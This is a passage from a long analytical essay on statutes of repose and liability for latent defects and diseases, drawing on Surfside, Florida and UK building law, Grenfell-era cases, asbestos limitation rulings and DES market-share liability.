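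NIST (2026) names the design and the construction as the two main causes of the building's low safety margins. The evidence for this is stronger than the evidence on why the building fell in 2021 and not in 2001, because anyone with the drawings and the 1981 code can repeat the strength calculation, while the timing is partly inferred by elimination. Investigators found no event that set off the collapse, which left slow decay, most likely corrosion. They recovered few steel bars from the most critical joints, but bars from nearby showed moderate to high corrosion. They also tested eight full-size replicas of the deck's joints, some with steel they had deliberately corroded, and concluded that moderate corrosion can weaken a joint significantly.

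Limitations in the 1981 codes also contributed. A program that checks a design only against the current code would miss a weakness that the code itself allows, whether an engineer or an AI tool produced the design.

Claimants could not use these findings in court, because the U.S. Code's *Structural failures* (2024) bars any part of a report from such an investigation as evidence in a suit for damages over the matters it covers. The rule presumably makes firms and witnesses more willing to cooperate with investigators. But victims of a latent defect must then pay their own experts to repeat work that took a federal agency years and required full-size replicas and hundreds of samples from the wreckage. An expert who examined the same concrete could presumably still testify, since the rule excludes the report itself.

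### Florida's cut-off, from 15 years to seven

Florida has changed its statute of repose for buildings several times. Judge Grimes (1986), in *American Liberty Ins. Co. v. West and Conyers*, recounts that the state's Supreme Court struck down a 12-year version in 1979. Florida's constitution guarantees access to the courts, so the legislature may abolish a right to sue only if it shows an "overpowering public necessity" and has no other way of meeting it. The legislature had given no reasons for the 12-year limit. It then passed nearly the same law again, with a 15-year limit and a preamble setting out its reasons. The new law took effect on 3 July 1980, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal (1985).

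Judge Grimes's court upheld the new version in a case about a Sarasota church building that was finished in 1960 and caught fire in 1981. The church's insurer blamed the architect, the contractor and the maker of a light fitting. The time for suing all three had run out before the fire started, and the court accepted that result. It distinguished an earlier case about a drug that a woman took during pregnancy in the 1950s. Her daughter could sue, although the harm became visible only after the daughter reached puberty, because the court considered that the injury had happened when her mother took the drug. Florida law therefore treated people with latent injuries more favourably than people hurt by latent defects, because a defect may injure nobody until the time for suing has passed.

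Under the 1980 law, the owners of Champlain Towers South had until about 1996 to sue the designers. According to NIST, their association made structural repairs in 1996 and 1997 because steel in the deck had corroded. An engineer who had recalculated the deck then might have found the original mistake, but quite possibly too late for the owners to sue.

The limit has become much shorter since then:

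| Law passed in | Cut-off | Starts from |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 15 years | The latest of several events, including the owner taking possession and the end of the designer's or builder's contract |
| 2006 | 10 years | The latest of the same events |
| 2023 | 7 years | The earliest of a temporary or full certificate of occupancy, a certificate of completion, or abandonment of the work |

The 2023 change passed the Senate 31 to 7 and the House 89 to 8, according to the Florida Senate's summary of the law, *Causes of Action Based on Improvements to Real Property* (2023). Owners who still had time left under the old rule got at least one more year. The new starting point matters as well as the new length. The Florida Senate's staff analysis, also titled *Causes of Action Based on Improvements to Real Property* (2023), explains that officials can issue a temporary certificate before all the work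 is finished if people can safely occupy part of the building.

Within the seven years, an owner has four years to sue. For a latent defect, those four years start when the owner discovers it or should have discovered it. The Florida Statutes' *Limitations other than for the recovery of real property* (2025) also provides that later repairs, even under warranty, do not extend the time. If the hypothetical block stood in Florida and received its certificate in 2028, the right to sue over the slab would end in 2035, a year before the earliest of the three failures.

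Buyers of new flats can lose most of this time, as Florida House of Representatives staff (2015) pointed out when analysing an earlier attempt to cut the limit to seven years. A condominium's developer may control the owners' association for up to seven years, and until the owners take control, they cannot make the association sue over defects in the common parts. The cut-off keeps running in the meantime, so a developer that kept control for all seven years could hand over the association just as the right to sue the developer expired. A bill to change the starting point again, the Florida Senate's *Causes of Action Based on Improvements to Real Property* (2026), died in committee this March.

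Cut-offs in other states differ widely. Using figures from 2014, the House staff counted 32 states with cut-offs of at least ten years, among them Texas, Illinois and, for latent defects, California. Virginia, Massachusetts and Washington had seven years or less. Tennessee allows four years from substantial completion, or five if someone is injured in the fourth. New York and Vermont are the only states without a statute of repose, according to National Law Review, though New York requires a claimant to give the designer notice before suing after ten years. Victims of the same design flaw may therefore be able to sue in one state but not in another, which is awkward when firms in many states use the same software.

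### Who paid

In May 2022 more than two dozen parties agreed to pay $1,021,199,000 for the deaths and injuries. The Miami Herald's *Judge approves ‘remarkable’ $1 billion Surfside condo collapse deal* (2022) reports that Judge Michael Hanzman gave final approval on 23 June, one day before the first anniversary of the collapse. None of the payers admitted fault. A separate $96 million settlement compensated the owners for their flats.

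The Real Deal's *Surfside collapse $1B settlement breakdown revealed* (2022) lists the contributions, most of which came from insurers. The law firm note Gerstle Snelson's *$1 Billion Surfside Settlement* gives the allegations against several of the payers. These were the main ones:

| Payer | Amount | Connection with the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Securitas, the building's security firm | $517.5m | Its guard did not sound the alarm that reached every flat |
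| Parties to Eighty Seven Park, the tower next door | About $400m | Claimants said that its construction had damaged the older building |
| Becker & Poliakoff, the association's law firm | $31m | It allegedly failed to review an engineer's report from 2018 |
| Western Waterproofing, a repair contractor | $25m | It had treated exposed steel and repaired concrete years earlier |
| Morabito, the association's consulting engineer | $16m | It had inspected the building in 2018 |
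| The original designers and builders | Nothing | The time for suing them had expired |

Securitas paid just over half the total over its conduct in the last few minutes before the collapse. The deck fell about seven minutes before the tower. The guard on duty called the emergency services twice and tried to phone residents one by one, but did not press the button for the general alarm, which had worked in a test on 8 June. A manager acknowledged that the company had not trained all its guards to use it. It is unclear how a jury would have ruled, but the evidence was recent and plentiful, including call records and witnesses, and the company still existed and had a great deal of insurance.

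The claim against the neighbours looks much weaker now than it did in 2022. The journal article *High-Rise Condominium Collapse*, written soon after the settlement, describes a lawsuit based largely on the claim that pile driving next door had destabilised the building's foundations. Contractors had driven steel sheets into the ground about nine feet from the older building's basement wall, and people inside felt the vibrations. According to Gerstle Snelson, the neighbours' geotechnical engineer had warned the developer that such vibrations could damage Champlain Towers. Four years later NIST concluded that the vibrations had been too small to harm the critical joints, and it also ruled out a foundation failure.

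No court tested any of these claims. Hanzman said that the settling parties had "a number of viable defenses" and that it would have been extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish the cause. He expected about 150 separate trials and well over a decade of litigation. With 98 deaths and an unpredictable jury, an insurer could reasonably pay a large sum to avoid that litigation even if its client had done nothing wrong. The settlement amounts therefore reflect who had insurance and could still be sued, and are a poor guide to who caused the collapse.

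Chance also played a large part. Securitas and the neighbours contributed about nine-tenths of the money. If the next plot had stayed empty and the association had staffed its own front desk, the other payers would have contributed roughly 100 million dollars, though the claimants would no doubt have pressed them harder. The owners themselves might then have become the main target. Hanzman thought it substantially likely that, if the case had run its course, liability for the deaths would have wiped out the value of the owners' property, since many people blamed them for poor maintenance.

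Florida's cut-off for suing the designers and builders probably made little difference to the victims. According to ABC News' *A deadly collapse at a Florida condo happened slowly over several weeks* (2026), the companies that designed and constructed the building no longer operate. An occurrence policy from 1981 would not have covered deaths in 2021, and a claims-made policy would have lapsed when the firms stopped paying for it. A right to sue would have been worth something only if someone had kept up run-off cover for forty years. A design review by an independent inspector before construction, as in France, would have been worth more, because the inspector would have had a good chance of noticing joints with less than half the required strength.

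### The engineers' case for a cut-off

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants every state to bar suits against engineers seven years after a building is complete, or eight if the injury happens in the seventh year. It argues that memories and evidence fade, and that engineers have no control over how owners maintain buildings that may last for many decades. Its model law would not protect an owner or tenant in control of the building, so they would be the ones left to sue after eight years. The American Institute of Architects' *Statutes of Repose* (2025) argues that the law has to set an end date because buildings outlive their clients and have no estimated shelf life. Florida's legislature said in 1980 that designers find insurance harder to get when their exposure never ends.

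The point about maintenance has some force at Surfside. Corrosion was most likely the final cause of the deck's failure, and the owners had put extra weight on the deck. But NIST attributed most of the problem to the original design and construction. Codes require large safety margins partly so that a building can survive some neglect, and an engineer who leaves out half the required strength at a joint has used up that margin before the owners have neglected anything.

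Forty years on, investigators still had the drawings and could measure the steel in the rubble, which was enough to show that the deck was too weak. They could not establish who had approved leaving bars out. A court would therefore have had good evidence against the designers for the flawed drawings, but much poorer evidence on how to divide the remaining blame among the engineer, the contractor and the inspectors. If an AI tool had sized the slab, the drawings would again show that the slab was too weak, and the gap in the evidence would be in the tool's logs.

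Liability cut-offs also contribute to the loss of evidence that their defenders cite in support of them. Rumberger's *Florida Legislature Makes Another Run at Revising the Statute of Repose*, a law firm's article on the 2023 proposals, notes that uncertainty about the end date leaves contractors and designers wondering when they can throw away old records. A certain end date lets them discard those records once it passes. A legislature could end liability after seven or ten years but still require firms to deposit their calculations, and the logs of any AI tool, for as long as the building stands. That would not compensate anyone, but it would let a later engineer find the mistake before the building fell.

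Florida's response to Surfside put more of the burden on owners. In 2022 it required condominium associations to hold enough money in reserve for major repairs, though it later gave them more flexibility after some residents faced very large bills. In 2023 it shortened the period in which builders can be held liable. Senate staff suggested that a shorter period might make it easier to tell a construction defect from poor maintenance. This seems right for a roof that leaks in year six, but it does not help with a flaw that stays hidden for thirty years.

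### Polluted water, and the claims that Congress reopened

American statutes of repose also cover harm from pollution. *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, the 2014 Supreme Court case about contaminated well water, arose in North Carolina, which barred such suits ten years after the defendant's last act. CTS sold the land in 1987, so the owners' time to sue ended in 1997, 12 years before they learned of the contamination.

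In 1986 Congress amended the federal clean-up statute so that state limitation periods for harm from toxic substances start only when the victim knows, or should know, the cause. The owners argued that the amendment also overrode North Carolina's ten-year cut-off, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Kennedy's opinion relied on the amendment's wording, which refers to statutes of limitations, and on a study that Congress had commissioned. The study recommended that states start limitation periods only when the victim discovers the harm, and separately that they repeal statutes of repose. This suggested to the majority that Congress knew the difference and had chosen to change only limitation periods.

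Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, objected that the ruling gives polluters a reason to hide contamination until the ten years are over. Her objection applies to design software too. A firm that discovered in year five that its tool understated column loads could warn every client and invite lawsuits or, in Florida, wait two more years and be safe from them. Some states lift the cut-off when a defendant conceals the problem, but the claimant has to prove the concealment.

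The same North Carolina law blocked claims by people who had lived or worked at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base whose drinking water contained industrial solvents and other chemicals from the 1950s to the 1980s. Many of them later developed cancer and other diseases. Within weeks of the *Waldburger* ruling, the state amended its law to exempt claims over polluted groundwater. That October a federal appeals court held that the amendment did not revive claims that had already expired, and that the old law made no exception for diseases that take a long time to appear. A Florida court might have compared these people to the daughter whose mother had taken the drug, but the North Carolina cut-off ran from the defendant's conduct, regardless of what had happened inside the victim's body.

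Congress overrode this result with the Camp Lejeune Justice Act of August 2022. Anyone who had spent at least 30 days at the base between August 1953 and the end of 1987 could claim for harm from the water, regardless of earlier time limits, and generally had two years to file. Congress also relaxed the standard of proof, so a claimant needs only evidence that a causal link is at least as likely as not. This change matters at least as much as lifting the time limits, because hardly anyone can show decades later that the water caused a particular cancer. In return, the Act rules out punitive damages and deducts certain government benefits that the claimant has already received for the same illness.

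Reopening these claims was easier than reopening most others because the defendant was the United States. Congress gave up the government's own defence and paid with public money. No private company lost a protection it had relied on, and no insurer had to revisit policies it had priced in the 1970s. In the same year, Britain took the harder step of reopening expired claims against private builders.

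## Britain's reopening of expired building claims after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside through combustible cladding fitted during a recent refurbishment. Surveyors then looked behind the walls of other blocks and found dangerous faults in many, often after the owners' time to sue had run out. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which revived claims in England and Wales over homes up to 30 years old and let courts make other companies in a builder's group pay.

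### Thirty years back, fifteen years forward

The Act works through the Defective Premises Act 1972, which requires anyone who takes on work in providing a home, including designers, to do it in a workmanlike or professional way and with proper materials, so that the home is fit to live in. They owe this duty to the client and to everyone who buys the home later. Later buyers need it because English negligence law rarely lets them recover the cost of repairing the building itself. But a claim under the 1972 Act used to expire six years after the home was finished, even if no one could have seen the fault by then.

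Section 135 of the 2022 Act, in force since 28 June 2022, inserted new time limits into the Limitation Act 1980. Claimants have 15 years to sue if their right to do so arose on or after that date and 30 years if it arose before. Both periods normally run from completion, so they also work as long-stops. The Oxford Law Blogs note that claimants whose 30 years were due to end within the Act's first year had until the end of that year.

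| Home finished | Old deadline | Deadline under the 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | March 1997 | None, since the 30 years ended in 2021 |
| September 1992 | September 1998 | June 2023 |
| March 2007 | March 2013 | March 2037 |
| March 2024 | March 2030 | March 2039 |

A builder who finished a block in 2007 can therefore be sued until almost the same date as one who finished in 2024. Parliament applied the longer period only to past work. If the hypothetical block stood in England, its owners could sue under the 1972 Act until 2043, which would cover a failure in 2036 but not one in 2046. RIBA's *New liability period for buildings comes into force on 28 June* (2022), a notice from the architects' professional body, warned small practices that the duty would also cover extensions and refits.

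### When a developer sues its engineer

Flat owners usually turn to the developer or the landlord rather than sue the engineer. The developer or landlord then tries to recover the money from whoever designed the building, as in *URS v BDW*, which the UK Supreme Court decided on 21 May 2025.

BDW, part of the Barratt housebuilding group, developed two sets of high-rise blocks between roughly 2005 and 2012, using structural designs by the engineering firm URS. According to Fenwick Elliott's *The Supreme Court Judgment ‘URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd’*, BDW discovered alleged design defects in late 2019, while it was checking its buildings after Grenfell. BDW had already sold the blocks and no owner had sued it, but it paid for repairs because the alleged defects could have endangered residents, and then sued URS.

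URS argued that BDW had volunteered to pay for the repairs and so could not pass on the bill. It also argued that the 30-year period applied only to claims under the 1972 Act itself, and that the Act protected the people who live in homes, not the companies that develop them. Finally, it argued that BDW could not claim a contribution, meaning a share of the cost from someone else liable for the same damage, before an owner had at least made a claim against BDW. The court unanimously rejected all four arguments, according to Serle Court's *Supreme Court judgment in URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd*, a note from the chambers of the government's barrister.

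By 2019 most owners were too late to sue BDW, which made its repairs seem voluntary. The 2022 Act treats the 30-year period as though it had always applied, so in law BDW had been liable to the owners all along. Mondaq's *Tort, contribution and Defective Premises Act 1972* summarises this as extending the 30 years to "onward" claims in negligence or for contribution. A developer can rely on its revived liability to the owners when it sues its engineer, although a negligence claim still has its own time limit.

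No court has found URS liable. The Supreme Court ruled on assumed facts, and Inner Temple Library's *URS Corporation Ltd v BDW Trading Ltd [2025] UKSC 21* (2025) indicates that a trial would address causation and damage, including whether BDW kept its losses down. But an engineer who signed a design in 2007 may now have to defend it until 2037, or slightly later if a developer settles with the owners near the deadline and then claims a contribution.

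The court's other three answers also apply to new buildings. They remove a reason for a developer to keep quiet, because it can repair a dangerous block before anyone sues and still claim against the designer. Florida's rule, by contrast, benefits a firm that discovers its mistake and waits.

### Orders against other companies

A revived claim is worth little against a company that has closed, and developers often set up a subsidiary for one project and wind it up once they have sold the flats. The 2022 Act created two kinds of order that can be made against the companies behind such a subsidiary. A court or tribunal can make either only if it considers the order "just and equitable", a phrase the Act does not define.

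| | Building liability order | Remediation contribution order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The High Court | The First-tier Tribunal, a quicker and cheaper forum |
| Who can apply | The Act sets no limit | People with an interest in the building, such as leaseholders, and certain public bodies |
| Who may have to pay | Companies associated with a company that is liable, even if that company has been dissolved | Landlords, developers and companies associated with them |
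| Which buildings | Any building, old or new | Blocks of at least 11 metres or five storeys, for work finished in the 30 years before the Act |

Constable (2026) gives the fullest account of a building liability order, in *Crest Nicholson Regeneration Limited & Ors v Ardmore Construction Limited (in Administration)*, a High Court judgment of 1 April 2026. Ardmore Construction built 19 blocks in Portsmouth for the developer Crest between 2007 and 2009. After the Grenfell fire, investigators reported combustible insulation and missing fire barriers there. Ardmore's own expert rated the overall risk from the outside walls as high, mainly because of a render that its makers had marketed as suitable for tall buildings. In August 2025 an adjudicator, whose rulings bind the parties until a court decides otherwise, ordered Ardmore to pay about £14.9 million. He found that Crest's contract claims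 had expired, leaving only its claim under the 1972 Act.

Ardmore had gone into administration the day before. Crest asked the court to make seven associated companies answer for the £14.9 million, and for whatever a trial might later add. They resisted on these grounds, among others:

- Parliament was aiming at shell companies set up for one project, and Ardmore had traded for 50 years. Constable thought the Act's purpose was wider. He also gave weight to the group's restructuring, which had set out to separate old liabilities from the rest of the business. He accepted that the timing of the administration was a coincidence.
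- Ardmore had lost £1.94 million on the project after overheads, while Crest had made a gross profit of £15.9 million. This carried little weight, because otherwise unsuccessful builders would escape the Act and successful ones would not.
- The seven companies might be unable to pay. The judge assumed that they might and still thought the order fair.
- Crest's consultants had approved the designs. The trial judge could reflect this later, since the court may pass on only part of a liability.
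- The group had already spent about £100 million on fire-safety defects elsewhere. This carried no weight in a case about Portsmouth.

The judge made the order before any trial of Ardmore's liability, partly so that both sides would know whether a trial was worth its cost. The companies have permission to appeal. Many of them have meanwhile gone into administration themselves, according to Osborne Clarke's *English High Court refuses stay and appeal in landmark building liability order* (2026), although the group's property business has not. The firm warns that owners whose defects have yet to appear may become unsecured creditors of these companies. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant for late-appearing harm, because the first claimants to get an order may use up the group's assets before others know they have a claim. Ardmore is only one group, though, and its main company had failed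 before any order.

The First-tier Tribunal made the leading remediation contribution order in *Triathlon Homes LLP v Stratford Village Development Partnership* (2024). The case concerned five blocks in the former Olympic Village in east London, where repairs were expected to cost more than £24.5 million. A public fund was paying for most of the work. Triathlon, which provides social housing there, wanted its share of the cost to come from the original developer and from Get Living, the company that had in effect owned the developer since 2018.

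The tribunal ordered both the developer and Get Living to pay. The developer's finances were shaky and it depended on a wealthy parent, which was the situation the rules on associated companies were meant for. Triathlon's motives did not matter, and the rise in value of Get Living's investment mattered little. The tribunal did not need to establish who had caused the defects. CMS's *FTT makes first contested Remediation Contribution Order under the Building Safety Act* explains that the developer and its associates pay first and can then pursue whoever was at fault. The Court of Appeal upheld the orders in 2025. The UK Supreme Court's case summary, *Stratford Village Development Partnership and another (Appellants) v Triathlon Homes LLP*, says the further appeal is limited to whether an order can cover costs from before the Act came into force, and gives a hearing date of 19 November 2026.

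A company's association with a developer is not enough on its own to make it pay. In November 2026 a tribunal ordered companies in the Urban Splash development group to repay the government £46.5 million for work on seven Manchester buildings. *Judgment handed down in one of 'The Lawyer's Top 20 Cases'* (Bailey, 2026), written for the chambers of a barrister on the winning side, describes an investment fund that avoided an order. One of the fund's entities counted as an associate because it shared a director with the developer, but it had no meaningful connection with the buildings, and an order would have fallen on outside investors.

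### Whether it is fair to reopen the past

Unlike the Camp Lejeune law, the British Act took a defence away from private firms, some of which had planned around it. The law firm Collyer Bristow compares the new 30-year limit with the earlier limits of six years, 12 for contracts under seal and 15 for negligence, and says the change raises a basic question about the balance between claimants and defendants.

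An architect who finished her last block of flats in 2006 and retired in 2012 might have bought six years of run-off insurance, then thrown out her drawings when it ended in 2018. That was prudent under the law at the time. In 2022 the law changed so that she could be sued until 2036, with no insurance and no drawings. Reopening expired claims cannot have made her more careful in 2006, so the case for it has to rest on compensation.

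The government argues that someone has to pay, and that those responsible should do so before residents or taxpayers. The housing ministry's *Court of Appeal confirms key leaseholder protections under Building Safety Act* (2025) stresses that the court found a fair balance between landlords' interests and the public interest in safe homes. Howard Kennedy's *From Olympic legacy to legal landmark* reports that in *Triathlon* the court also found the interference with property rights proportionate. Those rulings concerned landlords, developers and their associates, and they do not settle the position of a retired architect. The Act does require a court to dismiss a revived claim if hearing it would breach the defendant's human rights. Butler's *The Limitation Game* discusses challenges based on the right to a fair trial. A defendant whose evidence has gone would seem to have the best chance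 of succeeding with one.

The government's argument is strong against a builder that is still trading. The 1972 Act already required it to build homes fit to live in, and the old time limit only stopped people from enforcing that duty. The argument is weaker against associated companies, which had no such duty. One of the seven in the Ardmore case was formed in June 2024, 15 years after the Portsmouth blocks were finished. The argument still holds in that case because the same man had controlled the group throughout.

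Reopening claims once makes any later cut-off less credible. An insurer pricing cover for an engineer's work in 2027 has to consider that Parliament might one day extend the 15-year limit as well. That could make firms take somewhat more care over distant harm, but it could also make insurance against that harm harder to buy.

### Who has paid

Designers and many contractors carry professional indemnity insurance, normally on a claims-made basis, so firms pay for revived claims over old buildings through today's premiums. Insurers reacted to Grenfell by raising prices and excluding or capping fire-safety claims. The government eventually backed an insurance scheme for professionals who inspect external walls, because they were struggling to find cover.

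Ardmore's administrators put its spending on remedial work at more than £100 million, of which its principal insurers had agreed to pay £75 million. The group counted 49 projects, an average of around £2 million each. These figures cover only one contractor, so they don't show what the whole market has paid. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Act Raises Construction Biz Insolvency Risk* think the Act has increased the risk of insolvency for firms already squeezed by thin margins and late payment.

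When nobody is left to sue, others share the cost of repairs. The largest housebuilders have signed a contract with the government to repair dangerous blocks they developed in the 30 years before April 2022, and eligible developers that refuse to sign can lose the right to build. This brings in money without a lawsuit, but only from firms that still exist. Since 2022, large residential developers have also paid an extra 4% tax on profits above £25 million. A levy on new homes, due to begin in October 2026, should raise about £3.4 billion over ten years. The tax and the levy both fall on firms building now, including those that never fitted combustible cladding.

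Public money often pays for repairs first, because they cannot wait for a tribunal. Hodgson (2026), in *Tribunal rules Urban Splash companies liable for £46.5m remediation costs*, reports that the government has spent more than £60 million on the seven Manchester buildings. Even after winning a six-week hearing, the government stands to recover at most about three-quarters of that.

Most leaseholders who live in their flats pay nothing towards replacing cladding, and the Act caps their share of other fire-safety repairs, usually at £10,000, or £15,000 in London. Landlords are liable for much of the rest, though they may have bought the building long after the mistake. The landlord of a 1960s tower has gone to court to argue that this protection cannot reach back indefinitely, according to Law360's *Landlord Challenges 30-Year Limit In Cladding Costs Fight*. Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation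 To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs* reports that ministers have also introduced a bill to speed up repairs, with criminal penalties for obstructing them.

### The golden thread

Old claims are hard to try when no record shows what the builders did. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed building regulation for the government after Grenfell, proposed in 2018 that every tall residential block should have a "golden thread", a digital record of its design and every later change. Rules under the Building Safety Act 2022 have required such a record in England since October 2023 for residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall.

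The client must set up the record before construction starts and log each design change, the reason for it and who approved it. At completion the record passes to the "accountable person", usually the building's owner or manager, who must keep it accurate while people live there. A safety regulator must approve the design before work begins, and the finished building before anyone moves in. Investigators at Surfside could not establish who had allowed the contractor to leave out steel bars, which a log like this ought to show.

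Early compliance has been patchy. The regulator turned back many of the first applications to start construction because they did not show how the design met the building regulations, which suggests that the information was often incomplete from the start. Accountable persons for older blocks need only collect what they can reasonably obtain, which may be very little for a building from the 1970s. The oldest records under the new rules are about three years old, so nobody yet knows whether they will survive several changes of owner and software. The rules do not specifically require logs from AI design tools.

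The height threshold excludes many homes. Of the 18 lower blocks in Portsmouth, 13 have a top storey less than 18 metres above the ground. If Ardmore built those 13 today, it would probably not have to keep a golden thread for them, although the 1972 Act would still allow claims over them for 15 years.

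## Asbestos: disease that appears decades after exposure

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders and shipyards used for insulation and fire protection. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually grows in the lining of the lungs and is almost always fatal. A landlord can remove dangerous cladding from a block of flats once someone finds it, but doctors cannot remove asbestos dust from someone who inhaled it in 1970.

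Britain used asbestos most heavily between 1950 and 1980. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* reports 2,146 deaths from mesothelioma there in 2024, compared with about 2,500 a year in the 2010s and about a tenth of that in the early 1970s. The disease typically appears at least 30 years after exposure. The medical review *Emerging Strategies in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Pleural Mesothelioma* gives a range of 10 to 50 years, with medians above 40 for people who had only light or domestic exposure, so those with the least reason to suspect anything tend to fall ill latest after exposure. A ban does little for people who have already breathed in the fibres. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, but *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* still projects 19,092 deaths in those 15 years.

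This delay makes claims harder in four ways. The right to sue may end before the disease exists. The employer may have closed, and nobody may know who insured it. Evidence is scarce because workmates have died, and the patient, who is often the best witness, may die within a year of the first symptoms. Italy's national register sends trained interviewers to ask patients or their relatives where the patients worked and lived, but *Engaging Social Stakeholders in National Asbestos Research for Public Health* reports that the register could investigate exposure in only 78.4% of 37,003 cases. Finally, a patient who worked with asbestos for several employers cannot tell which employer's dust caused the cancer.

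### When the right to sue expires first

Hans Moor worked with asbestos in Switzerland until 1978. Doctors diagnosed his mesothelioma in 2004, and he sued his former employer the next year, shortly before he died at 58. Swiss law gave him ten years from the harmful act, so his claim had expired in 1988. In March 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had denied his family access to a court. The Council of Europe's *Howald Moor and Others v. Switzerland* explains that if science shows a person could not have known about a disease, the time limit must take that into account. In 2015 the Swiss courts let the family pursue the claim.

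The Swiss government had already proposed a 30-year limit. Parliament chose 20 years for death and personal injury, still counted from the harmful conduct, and did not revive expired claims. The new law took effect in January 2020.

Marcel Jann's case tested how much had changed. As a child he lived next to a factory in Niederurnen that made asbestos cement, played on its pipes and panels, and slept with his windows open to its dust. He moved away in 1972. The two men's dates show how little a longer limit achieves if it still starts from exposure:

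| | Hans Moor | Marcel Jann |
|---|---|---|
| Last exposure | 1978 | 1972 |
| End of a 10-year limit | 1988 | 1982 |
| End of a 20-year limit | 1998 | 1992 |
| End of a 30-year limit | 2008 | 2002 |
| Diagnosis | 2004 | 2004 |
| Civil claim | 2005 | 2009 |

Jann died in 2006. His widow and son claimed 110,000 Swiss francs, and in 2019 Switzerland's highest court rejected the claim as 27 years too late. In *Jann-Zwicker and Jann v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights again found a violation. It reasoned that a ten-year limit counted from exposure will always bar asbestos claims, and that a 20-year limit will probably do so very often. It left states free to choose the length of the limit, but objected to a starting date that can let the limit expire before anyone could know of the illness. It also held that the Swiss proceedings had taken too long, since the Swiss court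 had suspended them for more than four years while Parliament debated the reform.

This does not abolish long-stop time limits. Widmer Lüchinger (2025), in *Forever Chemicals and Tort Law*, stresses that the test is whether anyone could have detected the illness, not whether the patient knew about it. A person who felt well might still run out of time to sue if a scan could have revealed the disease. She thinks the rule extends to other diseases with a particularly long latency. She is more doubtful about cases where the illness shows early but science cannot yet connect it to a chemical.

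The rulings also cast doubt on longer limits that run from the defendant's act, including the European Union's 25-year limit for latent injury. Austria's supreme court had held that *Howald Moor* did not affect Austria's 30-year limit because it was so much longer than the limit in that case. Spitzer and Perner (2024) argue that Austria must reconsider after the Jann judgment, where the family had sued 37 years after the last exposure.

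The owners of the hypothetical flats would probably gain nothing from these cases. An engineer could find the weak slab in any year by recalculating it, so detecting the flaw is not scientifically impossible. The judges also relied on the importance of protecting people's bodies, which is a poor basis for a claim over repair bills.

Even the Jann family had not won compensation from the factory's owners by February 2025, more than 15 years after they sued. That month, in *4F_7/2025* (2025), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court set aside its earlier decision and sent the case back to the canton of Glarus. According to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss court approves appeal against asbestos ruling*, the Glarus court must now consider the ordinary time limit, which under the old law was one year from learning of the damage. The family could therefore overcome the long-stop and still lose because they sued too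 long after the diagnosis.

### Several employers and one cancer

English law normally requires a claimant to show that the defendant's breach probably caused the harm. If three employers each wrongly exposed a man to the same amount of asbestos, the chance that any particular one caused his cancer is about a third. Under this rule, he would lose against each of them, although at least one was almost certainly responsible.

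The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, faced this problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). One claimant, Mr Matthews, had swept up asbestos dust in a factory boilerhouse. According to CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*, he had only months to live when the court heard his case. Medical experts could not say whether one fibre, a few or many had started the disease, so nobody could identify the employer responsible. The Court of Appeal had rejected the claims for that reason.

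The House of Lords reversed this and accepted a weaker causal link, holding that an employer was liable if it had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos and so materially increased his risk of mesothelioma. Lord Bingham acknowledged that this could be unfair to an employer whose dust had done no harm, but he thought it much more unfair to leave the worker with nothing when all the employers had breached a duty meant to prevent this disease.

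He limited the rule to cases where the risk was known, each employer had broken its duty, asbestos at work was the only plausible cause, and scientists could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which doctors had negligently given a premature baby too much oxygen and the baby went blind. Four other conditions could equally have caused the blindness, so the parents still had to prove that oxygen was the cause.

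In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords held each employer liable only for its share of the risk, so a claimant could not recover the share of any firm that had gone out of business. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within three months, making each negligent employer liable for the whole loss.

The result can be harsh for employers. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of Enid Costello, whose employer had added only 18% to the asbestos she would have breathed from the general air. If risk rises in proportion to exposure, the chance that the employer's dust caused her illness was about 15%. The employer argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her exposure. The court rejected this argument, and the employer owed full damages.

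*Fairchild* would be hard to extend to a failed slab because its rule depends on a single harmful agent. A slab can fail for several unrelated reasons, so it is much closer to the case of the blind baby.

### A drug with 200 makers

Judith Sindell, the claimant in a California case, had developed a malignant bladder tumour but could not find out which company had made the DES her mother had taken. American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, after a delay of at least 10 or 12 years. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and pharmacists dispensed whichever brand was in stock.

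In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California rejected three existing ways to hold drug makers liable when the plaintiff could not show which of them had made the drug that harmed her. The first came from an earlier case in which two hunters had fired towards a man and one had hit him in the eye. The court had held both liable unless one could clear himself, but every possible culprit in that case was in court, whereas Sindell had sued only a few of the 200 makers. The second required an agreement among the companies to test the drug badly, which she had not shown. The third would have made the whole industry liable for following common standards, and the court refused partly because the government had set many of them.

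The justices voted four to three to create a new rule instead. A claimant who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug may recover from each in proportion to its sales. If a jury awards $1 million, a company with 30% of the market owes $300,000. A company avoids liability if it shows that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company did so by proving that it started production after Sindell was born.

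The majority argued that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had caused, but this holds only over many lawsuits. Justice Richardson objected in dissent that in any single case a company may have to pay even though it very probably did not cause the injury. He also said that the meaning of "substantial" was unclear. That criticism proved fair, since the Supreme Court of California had to return to the question five years later, when it decided that one maker with 10% of national sales was not enough. In 1988 the same court confirmed that a maker owes no more than its own share, so a claimant who can sue companies with only 60% of the market recovers 60% of her loss.

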